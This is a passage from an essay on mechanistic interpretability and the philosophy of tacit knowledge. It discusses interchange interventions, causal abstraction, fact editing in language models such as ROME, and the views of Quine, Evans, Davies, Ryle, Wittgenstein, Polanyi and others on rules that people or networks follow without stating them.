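Researchers therefore make many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the network's output equals the output that the hypothesis predicts. For *N* possible inputs,

accuracy = (1/*N*²) Σ_b Σ_s [network(b, s) = hypothesis(b, s)]

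Here b is the input on which the network runs, s is the input that supplies the copied state, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If each of the three numbers can be any whole number from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million swaps. A network that stored *b* + *c* in those neurons would match the *a* + *b* hypothesis on only 6.7% of the swaps.

The score can show that an account of a network is wrong even when the network makes no mistakes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The hypothesis about the network has two internal variables, and each allows 16 swaps. In 6 of the 32 swaps, the network's output differs from the one the hypothesis predicts, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%.

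If every swap matches, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it is a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to states of the network and behave as those states do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this relation as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability research that looks for mechanisms. Perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complicated real tasks, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a graded score. Because a network may spread one quantity over many neurons, the paper's method re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, swaps the values of some of these, and converts the result back into ordinary activations.

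### What a high score leaves open

Even a perfect score does not prove that the network has already added *a* and *b* at the place where the researcher made the swap. Suppose she swaps *a* and *b* at the input, before the network has calculated anything. The network now receives (4, 5, 3) and outputs 12, and as long as it adds correctly, it will match the hypothesis on all million swaps. If she always swaps both numbers together, the test cannot distinguish their stored sum from the two numbers stored separately.

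The problem also arises in real networks. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reports tests on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The hypothesis that the model had already computed the total scored perfectly at every layer. But in layers 1 to 4, hypotheses in which the three numbers were still separate also scored high, and the paper concludes that the model had not yet added anything there. A researcher who had tested only the first hypothesis could easily have placed the addition too early.

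A high score also applies only to the inputs tested. Swaps with numbers up to 10 do not show what the network does with 500. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behaviour and a range of examples.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from neuroscience to illustrate a further weakness of other interventions. If researchers briefly silence a particular region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing immediately gets worse. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The brief silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region does. Something similar happens in language models. When researchers disable an attention head, one of the units that move information between words, later components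 partly make up for the loss. Interchange interventions reduce this problem because they insert a state that the network produced on another input, but the combination of old and new states may still never occur in normal use.

Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does. They recommend that researchers predict before an intervention which other quantities should change and which should stay the same. In the adding network, for instance, replacing the stored *a* + *b* should leave the representation of *c* unchanged. In *Reconciling ontic and epistemic constraints on mechanistic explanation, epistemically*, van Eck makes a related point about mechanisms in general, arguing that scientists have to discover what role each part plays before they can describe or understand the mechanism.

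### What makes an account of a mechanism good

Even if the *a* + *b* hypothesis passes every test, it doesn't explain how the network adds *a* and *b*. Explaining that would mean describing smaller parts of the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare this with biology, where a nerve cell's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and also has its own mechanism, made of ion channels. They argue that no level is uniquely mechanistic and that the best level depends on what researchers want to do, such as control a model's outputs or detect deception.

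Evidence can narrow the choice of level. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier studies found that the algorithms in language models' circuits stayed fairly constant across training and model size, even when the components carrying them out changed. If so, a description of the algorithm would apply more widely than a description of the components, which would be true of one model at one point in training. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the level as a hypothesis instead of assuming that the right level is the one where their method happened to find something.

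Craver calls an account with unexplained steps a sketch. "The brain encodes memories, stores them and retrieves them" is a sketch because it doesn't say how the brain does any of this. Filling in the steps lets scientists answer more questions about what would happen if something were different. But an account with every detail would fit only one system, and scientists usually want to generalise. Craver holds that an account should include all the relevant factors and only those, which rules out a printout of a network's weights.

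Accuracy under intervention cannot be the only other criterion, since a complete copy of the network would match the original on every swap without being any simpler. But simplicity is hard to define. Counting variables does not measure it, because a single variable could hold a list of a thousand numbers. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) draw criteria for mechanistic interpretability from several schools of philosophy of science, and they say the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity.

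Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct division into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, may find one feature or several finer ones, depending on the experimenter's settings. Many researchers regard this as a defect because they assume there are true features to find. Williams and colleagues question that assumption and would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict and intervene. They expect different divisions to suit different purposes.

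This pluralism is reasonable when accounts differ only in detail, but not when they predict different results for the same intervention. A group of neurons that yields 14 after the swap from (4, 7, 4) does not store *b* + *c*, whatever the researcher's purpose.

### No agreed definition

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many instead work from the informal assumptions that activations encode features, that layers combine features in circuits, and that circuits carry out algorithms people can at least partly understand.

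Definitions disagree about that last assumption. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term only for explaining the parts in a way people can interpret, and treats finding the parts as a separate, earlier task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), side with Craver and require explanations to be ontic, causal and falsifiable. The definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* requires a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is localized, built from simpler parts, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention. It does not mention human understanding.

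The choice of definition would matter for an account with ten thousand interacting variables that a computer could test but no person could follow. That account could satisfy the definition in *From Approximation to Emergence*, but under Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition, interpretation would be unfinished.

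## Rules a network follows without stating them

Linguists often explain what people say by citing rules that the speakers themselves cannot state. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into the question "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" and never into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", but few of them can explain why. A linguist can: the "is" that moves to the front belongs to the main clause, even when another "is" comes before it. Noam Chomsky held that speakers tacitly know rules like this one and draw on them whenever they speak or listen. (Michael Polanyi, who popularised the phrase "tacit knowledge", used it in a different sense, for skills and perceptions that he thought no one could put fully into words.)

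If networks follow rules they cannot state, as Chomsky argued speakers of a language do, an explanation of a decision could be a statement, as Hempel and Oppenheim required, and also describe a real mechanism, as Craver requires. But an investigator would have to supply the statement.

### Quine's Danish schoolboys

Complicated equations describe how a cyclist rounds a corner, but nobody supposes that she knows them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses this comparison to ask why we should say that speakers know the rules of grammar, rather than just that the rules describe how they speak.

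Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, made the doubt more precise with an imagined case. Two systems of English grammar allow exactly the same sentences. In Denmark, the boys at one school learn English by one system and the boys at another school learn it by the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each system guides only half of them. For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Native speakers learned English by neither system, so both systems merely fit what they say, as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone.

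Chomsky wanted something between fitting a rule and being guided by it. On his view, one of the two grammars could be the right one for native speakers because they had it implicitly in mind. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could decide between the grammars. Suppose one divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is correct would not help, because the linguist doesn't yet know what would make a division correct and so doesn't understand his own question. Quine thought better evidence might come from other habits of the speakers, such as which transformations of a sentence they accept.

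In Quine's terms, the school method and the two paths both fit Claude 3.5 Haiku's sums, but only the two paths guide it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that if the best simulation of some behaviour runs through a series of steps, the organism tacitly knows those steps, because like effects have like causes. The addition case is a reason not to rely on this principle for networks, since a short program that carries digits would simulate the model's correct sums perfectly whether or not the model carries digits itself.

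### A hundred sentences

Gareth Evans gave a better answer to Quine in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, in which every sentence consists of one name and one predicate. This gives 100 sentences, such as "Anna sings" and "Ben sleeps". One person could know what they all mean through 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another could know the same thing through 21 axioms. Ten give the person each name stands for, ten give what each predicate is true of, and the last is the rule that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of the person its name stands for.

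The two sets of axioms assign the same meaning to every sentence, so they are as hard to tell apart as Quine's two grammars. Evans proposed reading the axioms as claims about causes inside the speaker. A speaker with 21 axioms has a single internal state for "Anna", which contributes to her understanding of all ten sentences that contain the name, while a speaker with 100 axioms has ten unconnected states, one for each sentence.

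This difference should affect how the two speakers learn and lose the language. If the speaker with shared axioms has learned "Anna sings", "Anna sleeps" and "Ben sings", she should understand "Ben sleeps" the first time she hears it, while the speaker with separate axioms has to learn it separately. If an injury destroys the state for "Anna", the speaker with shared axioms should lose ten sentences at once, while the other speaker should lose only one sentence if one of her 100 states is destroyed. Neither test requires anyone to state a rule, so Evans's answer gives Quine the observable evidence he asked for.

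The test can even separate very similar sets of axioms. Building the rule for combining names and predicates into each of the ten predicate axioms would leave 20 axioms instead of 21. The philosopher Martin Davies subtitled his 1987 article on Evans's proposal "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?" The difference can matter, at least in principle, because a single injury could take away all 100 sentences if the combining rule has its own internal state. If it doesn't, the loss of any single state would take away no more than ten.

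Psychologists have to wait for injuries like these, but researchers can damage any part of a network, restore it, and then damage another.

### Davies's conditions for a network

In 1990 Davies turned this idea into three conditions that a neural network must meet to count as having tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the conditions with an imaginary network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

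Davies's condition of semantic description requires a network's inputs and outputs to mean something. The prompts are meaningful, and they fall into patterns. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" belong together because completing either one requires the same fact.

The most important condition is causal systematicity, which requires inputs that share a pattern to lead to their outputs through a shared internal cause. Davies calls this cause a causal common factor. In the imaginary network, one such factor would handle every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each prompt separately could give the same answers and still fail this condition. Similarly, Evans's speaker with 100 axioms understands every sentence without having a state for "Anna".

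Davies also required syntactic structure, by which he meant a physical property that all inputs of one kind share and that triggers the common factor. For example, one unit might be active whenever the prompt concerns the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought that the networks of his day failed this last condition. They represented each word as a pattern across many units, and the pattern varied with context, so the one for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differed from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no single property, nothing guarantees that they will engage the same cause.

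Budding replies that the condition is too strict. She argues that a network need only represent inputs with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, as large language models do, because this lets it recognise them and process them alike. Her weaker condition may not be needed for many prompts. GPT-J, an early language model with 6 billion parameters, gives a word the same starting list of numbers in every prompt and mixes in the context only afterwards, so prompts that contain the name "Eiffel Tower" share an identical property at the input. The weaker condition matters for prompts that refer to the tower in other words, but Budding needs evidence from interventions to show that the network handles those prompts through the same cause, because similarity alone does not show this.

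### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Lam (2022), in *Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that every explanation of an AI system expresses a rule, and that the system tacitly knows that rule only if someone can locate it among the system's internal parts. Many popular methods don't attempt this. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, alters an input in many small ways, records the outputs and fits a simple formula to them. Lam objects that such methods offer only a statistical argument for their explanations, showing, in Quine's terms, that a rule fits the system's behavior. Lam concludes that only methods like those of the researcher Chris Olah, which look for internal parts that people can interpret, can show that a system has tacit knowledge.

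Budding's main evidence is an experiment that both located and changed something inside a network. Kevin Meng and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), first looked for the place where a language model stores a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a close relative of the interchange intervention. After the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might give "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", this probability falls to 0.001. They then copy internal states from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and calculate

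tracing effect = P(Seattle, with noise and the copied state) − P(Seattle, with noise only)

A large effect means the copied state carries information about the answer. The largest average effects were in certain early and middle layers of the network.

Meng and colleagues took these layers to work rather like a dictionary. A layer receives a list of numbers *k* that stands for the Eiffel Tower, and its table of weights *W* turns this into another list, *Wk*, that carries facts about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, the researchers searched for a list *v* that would make the model answer "Rome", and then replaced *W* with

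*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

Rank-one model editing (ROME) uses a vector *u* for which *u*ᵀ*k* = 1, so *W′k* equals *v*. The product of *u*ᵀ with most other inputs is close to zero, so other facts stay nearly unchanged.

The edited model placed the tower in Rome when given the original prompt and usually when given a paraphrase, while its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. Budding points out that one would expect this if a causal common factor lay behind all the prompts about the tower's location. If the model had memorised each prompt separately, the edit would have changed only one answer. She calls the evidence preliminary because some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases and some affected unrelated answers.

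Even a perfect result would show only that many wordings of a single fact have one cause. That falls short of Evans's 21 axioms, where the state for "Anna" combines with ten different predicates to yield ten different facts.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well an edit will work there. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and tried editing each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for the editing method ROME, edits achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the probability of the new answer. But they worked slightly less well on facts that tracing linked more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted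 for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer accounted for an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

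A model may gather information about a subject over many layers, and an edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. If so, tracing would show where the model carries a fact, and editing would show where someone can change its answer. An edit could then make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome without changing whatever had made it answer Paris. The paraphrases used to test these edits also keep the subject's exact name. The edits therefore show that prompts naming the Eiffel Tower pass through some point where a researcher can redirect them all, but this could simply be where the model processes the name.

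Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more striking failure in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier work, they picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by shifting those activations in a fixed direction. The same shift did much less on 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the chosen heads were special. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective.

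The same worry applies to ROME, because it also searches for whatever internal state will produce the new answer. Such a search can create a behaviour at a place that previously had little to do with it. The two cases still differ considerably, since ROME edits layers rather than attention heads, and its target here is the location of one tower rather than truthfulness across hundreds of questions.

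These results are a bigger problem for Lam's criterion than for Davies's. Lam requires investigators to locate the rule, and a successful edit is poor evidence of where the rule is. Davies requires a common cause, which could be spread over several layers, as Budding notes in discussing the findings of Hase and colleagues. But Budding still has to show that such a cause exists, and the edits alone do not show this.

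The "6 plus 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a more convincing example of a common cause, because the model used it for both plain sums and citations. The researchers swapped it for another feature they had found in the model's ordinary processing, rather than tuning a new state until it gave the answer they wanted.

### Hard to find, or impossible to describe?

Budding distinguishes two senses in which a network's rule could be tacit. A rule is epistemically tacit if people need special tools and much interpretation to find it. For example, a rule that makes verbs agree with their subjects might be spread over thousands of weights, but researchers can write it down once they have found it. A rule is metaphysically tacit only if no one could describe the internal structures behind it in meaningful terms, even in principle.

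The rules that linguists study are tacit only in the epistemic sense, and so is Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule for last digits. Budding adds that even the metaphysical sense depends partly on the observer, because a structure that can't be described in everyday terms might be describable in technical ones. So there could be structures that no one can describe yet but that a future science could.

Davies's conditions do not settle which kind of rule a network has, because they require the inputs and outputs to have meanings but not the common factor that links them. An investigator could establish that a single internal state leads from every prompt about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris". She could then put the rule into words without being able to say what the state that carries it out represents.

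### Is it knowledge?

Some philosophers accept that states like these exist but deny that they are knowledge. Stephen Stich observed in 1971 that someone who knows a thing has usually thought of it, will say so if asked, and can at least understand a sentence that expresses it. Ordinary speakers rarely meet any of these conditions for the rules of grammar. Thomas Nagel had suggested that speakers come close to knowing the rules, because people often recognise a well-stated rule "from the inside" as one they were following all along. Stich doubted that this would happen with the abstract and technical rules that linguists propose.

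Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, identified two features that distinguish beliefs from the hidden states that help to produce them. People have conscious access to their beliefs and can combine them to draw conclusions. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is correct, then Chomsky is badly mistaken. Her own brain may use that rule whenever she speaks, but this will not lead her to conclude that he is mistaken. Evans took a similar view of his own tacit axioms. Someone who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide can use that belief to protect herself, warn her friends or poison her enemies, whereas a rule of grammar serves only to produce and understand sentences.

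Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton, whom Budding also cites among the doubters, define tacit knowledge differently. According to a review of their book *Tacit Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they take it to be practical know-how that no general formula captures but that people can still articulate fully in context. Thornton (2012) gives practical demonstration as one way to articulate it. A rule of grammar is almost the reverse, since a linguist can write it as a general formula but the speaker who follows it cannot articulate it at all.

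Budding's example and the addition example differ on Stich's two features. Budding describes an edited model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. This suggests that the tower's location combines with other facts, unlike a rule of grammar, which is isolated. A language model can also state where the tower is. In these respects the fact resembles an ordinary belief, which makes it an odd example of tacit knowledge in the linguists' sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule for last digits is a much better example, because the model followed the rule and then described a different method. For the same reason, the rule is a poor candidate for knowledge by Stich's standard.

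Collins, in *Chomsky, Cognizing, and Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Chomsky always used "knowledge" only to name what linguistics has to explain, without committing himself to the kind of state that explains it. Budding likewise sets aside whether "knowledge" is the right word and relies on the claim about causes. Researchers who want to know how a network reaches its answers can do the same, since Evans's tests work whatever one calls the states they reveal. The word matters more when someone treats a rule as the network's own reason for a decision. Sellars and Brandom require that a reason be something one can offer when the decision is challenged, and a network cannot offer a rule that it can neither report nor draw conclusions from.

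## Philosophers on knowing more than one can say

Speakers of English cannot state the rule by which they form questions, but a linguist can, so that skill can be put into words. Several twentieth-century philosophers pointed out that knowing the words does not give someone the skill. A person can read and understand all the rules for cycling or chess and still fall off the bicycle or lose the game. These philosophers concluded that skill involves more than knowing truths, and some also held that no one could put certain skills into words at all. That second claim is much harder to establish, because a description that fails to teach a skill may still describe it correctly.

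### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against many philosophers' assumption that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule or truth and then applies it. He pointed out that people can also consider rules well or badly, since they may think of the wrong rule, or of the right one too late. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world in which nobody can borrow money because nobody has any to begin with.

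He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he would misapply that too.

Ryle takes another example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts the premises of an argument, P, and understands its conclusion, C, but does not see that C follows. The teacher adds "if P, then C". The pupil accepts this too but still does not see that C follows, and adding "if P, and if P then C, then C" does not help either. The pupil already has enough truths but lacks the ability to draw a conclusion from them.

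Ryle thought rules were useful. People who could already cook extracted the principles in cookery books from their own practice, and these principles help beginners. He also granted that we can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. So his argument limits how much statements can help a learner, but not what an observer can state about a performance.

He was less sympathetic to the idea that an untaught player knows the maxims "implicitly". He objected that someone might have implicit maxims too and still play like a fool. This objection works against maxims that a person merely stores, but it is weaker against tacit rules in Davies's sense, because those are internal causes of what someone does and so cannot go unused as a memorised sentence can.

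### Wittgenstein's table of letters

Ludwig Wittgenstein found a related regress in the way people interpret rules. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a pupil who copies a printed text by hand, using a table with printed letters in one column and handwritten ones in the other. The pupil is supposed to read straight across, but he might always write *b* for A, *c* for B and so on, and *a* for Z. He would still be using the table, but reading it diagonally. The teacher could add arrows to show how to read the table, but the pupil might read those in an unexpected way too, and the teacher would then have to add more arrows to explain the first ones.

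Wittgenstein's paradox is that a rule could never determine what to do, because "every course of action can be brought into accord with the rule". He thought the mistake was to expect a further interpretation behind every rule. At some point people just go on as they were trained to, and they show that they grasp the rule by what they do next and what they treat as an error.

Wittgenstein also doubted that finding an inner mechanism would tell us what reading is. When a teacher says that a pupil can now read, she is describing a change in how he responds to new words, and there need not be an answer to which word he read first. But if a machine turned marks into sounds, like a pianola, we could say that it began to read when someone connected certain parts with wires. Wittgenstein considers the reply that we would find a similar connection in the pupil if we knew more about the brain, and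 asks how much anyone knows about such connections.

The argument concerns what "reading" means, so mechanists can still look for the causes of a pupil's correct pronunciation. But it raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes to judge correctness by examining a mechanism. A study of the pupil's brain might show that he reads the table diagonally, but this is a mistake only because of how people customarily use such tables.

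### Faces and bicycles

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, tried to explain why people know things they cannot tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the difference between attending to something and relying on it. A blind man exploring with a stick relies on the jerks against his palm, but he attends to the object at the far end and feels the contact there. Polanyi calls his awareness of the object focal and his awareness of the jerks subsidiary. In skilled perception and action, people rely on many particulars while attending to the whole they form.

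Most people can recognise an acquaintance at a glance, but any description they give of the face would fit millions of others. The British police of the time asked witnesses to assemble a likeness from a file of 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features, and even this was only one clue among several. Photographs may not be enough to identify someone either. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a man suspected of being his accomplice and recognised him only in a film that showed him walking.

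Concentrating on the particulars of a skill can destroy it. Polanyi (1966) points out in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may be unable to go on playing. The same article describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not say which ones they were. The experimenters could have listed them from the start, so this knowledge was tacit only for the participants.

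Cycling is a similar case. Polanyi writes out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright:

*r* ∝ *v*²/*α*

Here *α* is the angle at which she is off balance, *v* is her speed, and *r* is the radius of the curve she must steer towards the side she is falling to. If she doubles her speed, she needs a curve with four times the radius to correct the same lean. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. Similarly, people who put on spectacles that swap left and right get no help from knowing that they need only swap everything back. They blunder about for days before they learn to see with the spectacles.

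Polanyi concedes that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that it may be possible to find out how cyclists balance. He rightly adds that people could cycle before anyone had found this out. He also says that motion studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised each fragment still has to discover the knack of combining them. But this shows a gap in the description only if a complete description must teach its reader the skill, and there is no reason to require that. An accurate account of a tennis serve can be complete even if most of its readers still can't serve well.

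His most general claim is that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because someone has to understand the words, and adding more words can't replace that understanding. Ryle and Wittgenstein would agree. But this is as true of Hempel and Oppenheim's explanation of the thermometer as of an explanation of how people recognise faces, so it is no reason to think that face recognition in particular can't be explained in words.

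### From novice to expert

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, tried to describe how people come to do without rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report funded by the US Air Force, based their account on chess players, language learners and pilots. They called the stages novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, uses somewhat different stages and illustrates them with driving:

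| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes into second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | On the curve of a motorway exit, chooses to concentrate on speed, then works out whether it is too high and whether to brake |
| Proficient | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do about it |
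| Expert | Lifts her foot and brakes by the right amount without deciding to |

Words are already inadequate at the second stage of learning a skill. Stuart Dreyfus holds that no list of features can adequately describe the sound of a racing engine, so the learner has to hear a few well-chosen examples.

The brothers also tested Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, by having him play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence, though from a single player, that Kaplan did not need the kind of conscious calculation he was using for the sums. He may still have been following rules without being aware of them.

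The 1980 report also cites an experiment in which 24 people had to decide which envelopes to turn over to check the rule "if a letter is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it". Of the 24, 22 got it right, but only seven did when arbitrary symbols replaced the envelopes, even though the logic was the same. People reason better about familiar things than about symbols, but they might do so by using rules specific to familiar situations, so the result does not count against the idea that people reason by following rules.

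Dreyfus and Dreyfus admit they have no argument in principle against the idea that the brain stores experience as abstract rules. They say only that there is "not a shred of experimental evidence" for it. Much of their own evidence comes from skilled people's descriptions of what they do, which is weak evidence about hidden rules because people may follow rules without noticing, as English speakers may when they ask a question.

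Their account of expertise even suggests what a set of rules might look like. An expert chess player is thought to distinguish about 100,000 types of position, each with its own response. One could write this as 100,000 rules of the form "in a position of type *k*, play *m*". The hard part would be saying what makes a position belong to type *k*, and the brothers think verbal definitions fail there.

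### "This is a way to do it"

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is so. On their definition, quoted in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some relevant way, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

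Without the last clause, the definition would count too many people as knowing how to do something. Rusu's *Practical Modes of Presentation* (2025) gives the example of scoring in football. You may know that kicking the ball in a certain way is a way to score, and still not know how to score. Likewise, Hannah might watch a friend cycle past and think, correctly, "that is a way for me to ride", without being able to ride.

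A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. In Stanley and Williamson's example, John looks into a mirror, mistakes it for a window and sees someone whose trousers are on fire. The trousers are John's, but he will put out the fire only when he thinks of them as his own. Stanley and Williamson suggest that Hannah and her friend may likewise think of one fact in different ways, only one of which enables a person to ride.

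This reply also offers a way to avoid Ryle's regress. Stanley (2011) argues in *Know How* that knowledge of a fact can guide action directly, and that people wrongly picture it as something to contemplate. If so, a skilled person need not consider the fact before acting, and the regress never starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle by pointing out that by knowing-that he meant considering recipes or other instructions in order to guide one's actions. On that reading, the two sides agree on the main point, that people can act skilfully without consulting instructions.

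It is less clear what a practical mode of presentation is. According to Rusu, Stephen Schiffer made the most notable challenge to the notion. One worry is that thinking of a way of riding "practically" may just be the ability to ride that way. In that case the definition explains Hannah's ability in terms of that same ability.

If Stanley and Williamson are right, what Hannah knows is a proposition, which is true or false like any other. She can express it by getting on her bicycle and saying "this is a way to do it", but "this" refers to a method that only the demonstration shows. Someone who read her sentence in a letter would learn only that she has some way of riding, whereas they could fully understand "the bank refused the loan because she owes £20,000" without a demonstration.

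So anyone who demands an articulated explanation has to say what would count as one. Almost any skill would meet the demand if a true proposition that somebody knows is enough, but Hannah's sentence fails if people must be able to check it and pass it on without seeing the demonstration. An engineer might do better by specifying the angles, speeds and curves that make up Hannah's way of riding. On Stanley and Williamson's account, the engineer would then know the same fact as Hannah but think of it theoretically. An investigator could therefore state exactly what a skilled person knows, even if nobody could learn to ride from the statement.

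### Networks and "Polanyi's revenge"

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists used neural networks as models of the mind. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave the best-known account of how such networks relate to rules stated in words. He valued knowledge put into words because people can share and check it, and because beginners can use it before they have any experience. But he did not think intuition worked by applying such rules.

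A rule such as "if A, then B" is hard, meaning it always applies when A holds. The connections in a network act as soft constraints, which other connections can outweigh. Suppose an active unit excites a second unit with a strength of 0.6. On its own, this connection looks like the rule "if the first unit is active, so is the second". If a third active unit inhibits the second with a strength of 0.9, the total is −0.3 and the second unit stays off. One could add an exception for the third unit, but every further unit connected to the second might require another.

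Smolensky's units also stand for details finer than the concepts people consciously use. He concluded that rules stated in everyday concepts describe such a network only approximately, though sometimes very well, and that complete and precise descriptions are generally manageable only at the level of the units. The limit applies only to descriptions in everyday concepts. He expected exact mathematical theories at the level of the units, as John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, recognised in his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*. In 1988 Smolensky was unsure whether networks could perform high-level mental tasks at all, a doubt that language models have since removed.

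The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati brought Polanyi into the discussion of modern networks in a 2021 essay in Communications of the ACM. Programs could play chess and reason in specialised fields long before they could recognise faces, because people could put their knowledge of chess into words but not their knowledge of faces. Computers learned to recognise faces once researchers had enough labelled examples to train them without stating a method.

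Kambhampati uses the phrase "Polanyi's revenge" to describe how researchers then began to make systems learn from examples even when people already had explicit knowledge to give them. One team trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple, known rules. He thinks this practice makes systems less safe and harder to understand, and mentions a commercial program for detecting skin cancer that was easily misled by surgical ink marks beside harmless moles. People can now give language models explicit instructions in ordinary sentences, which addresses part of his complaint, but following instructions does not make a model's internal workings any easier to read.

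### Are the valuable abilities the ones no rule captures?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same history. The argument relies on expert systems, the programs that dominated artificial intelligence in the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down what they said as if-then rules and had a computer apply them. Expert systems did well in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. Cheng's argument runs as follows:

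1. Suppose someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input.
3. Any such set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly those that readable rules cannot fully capture.

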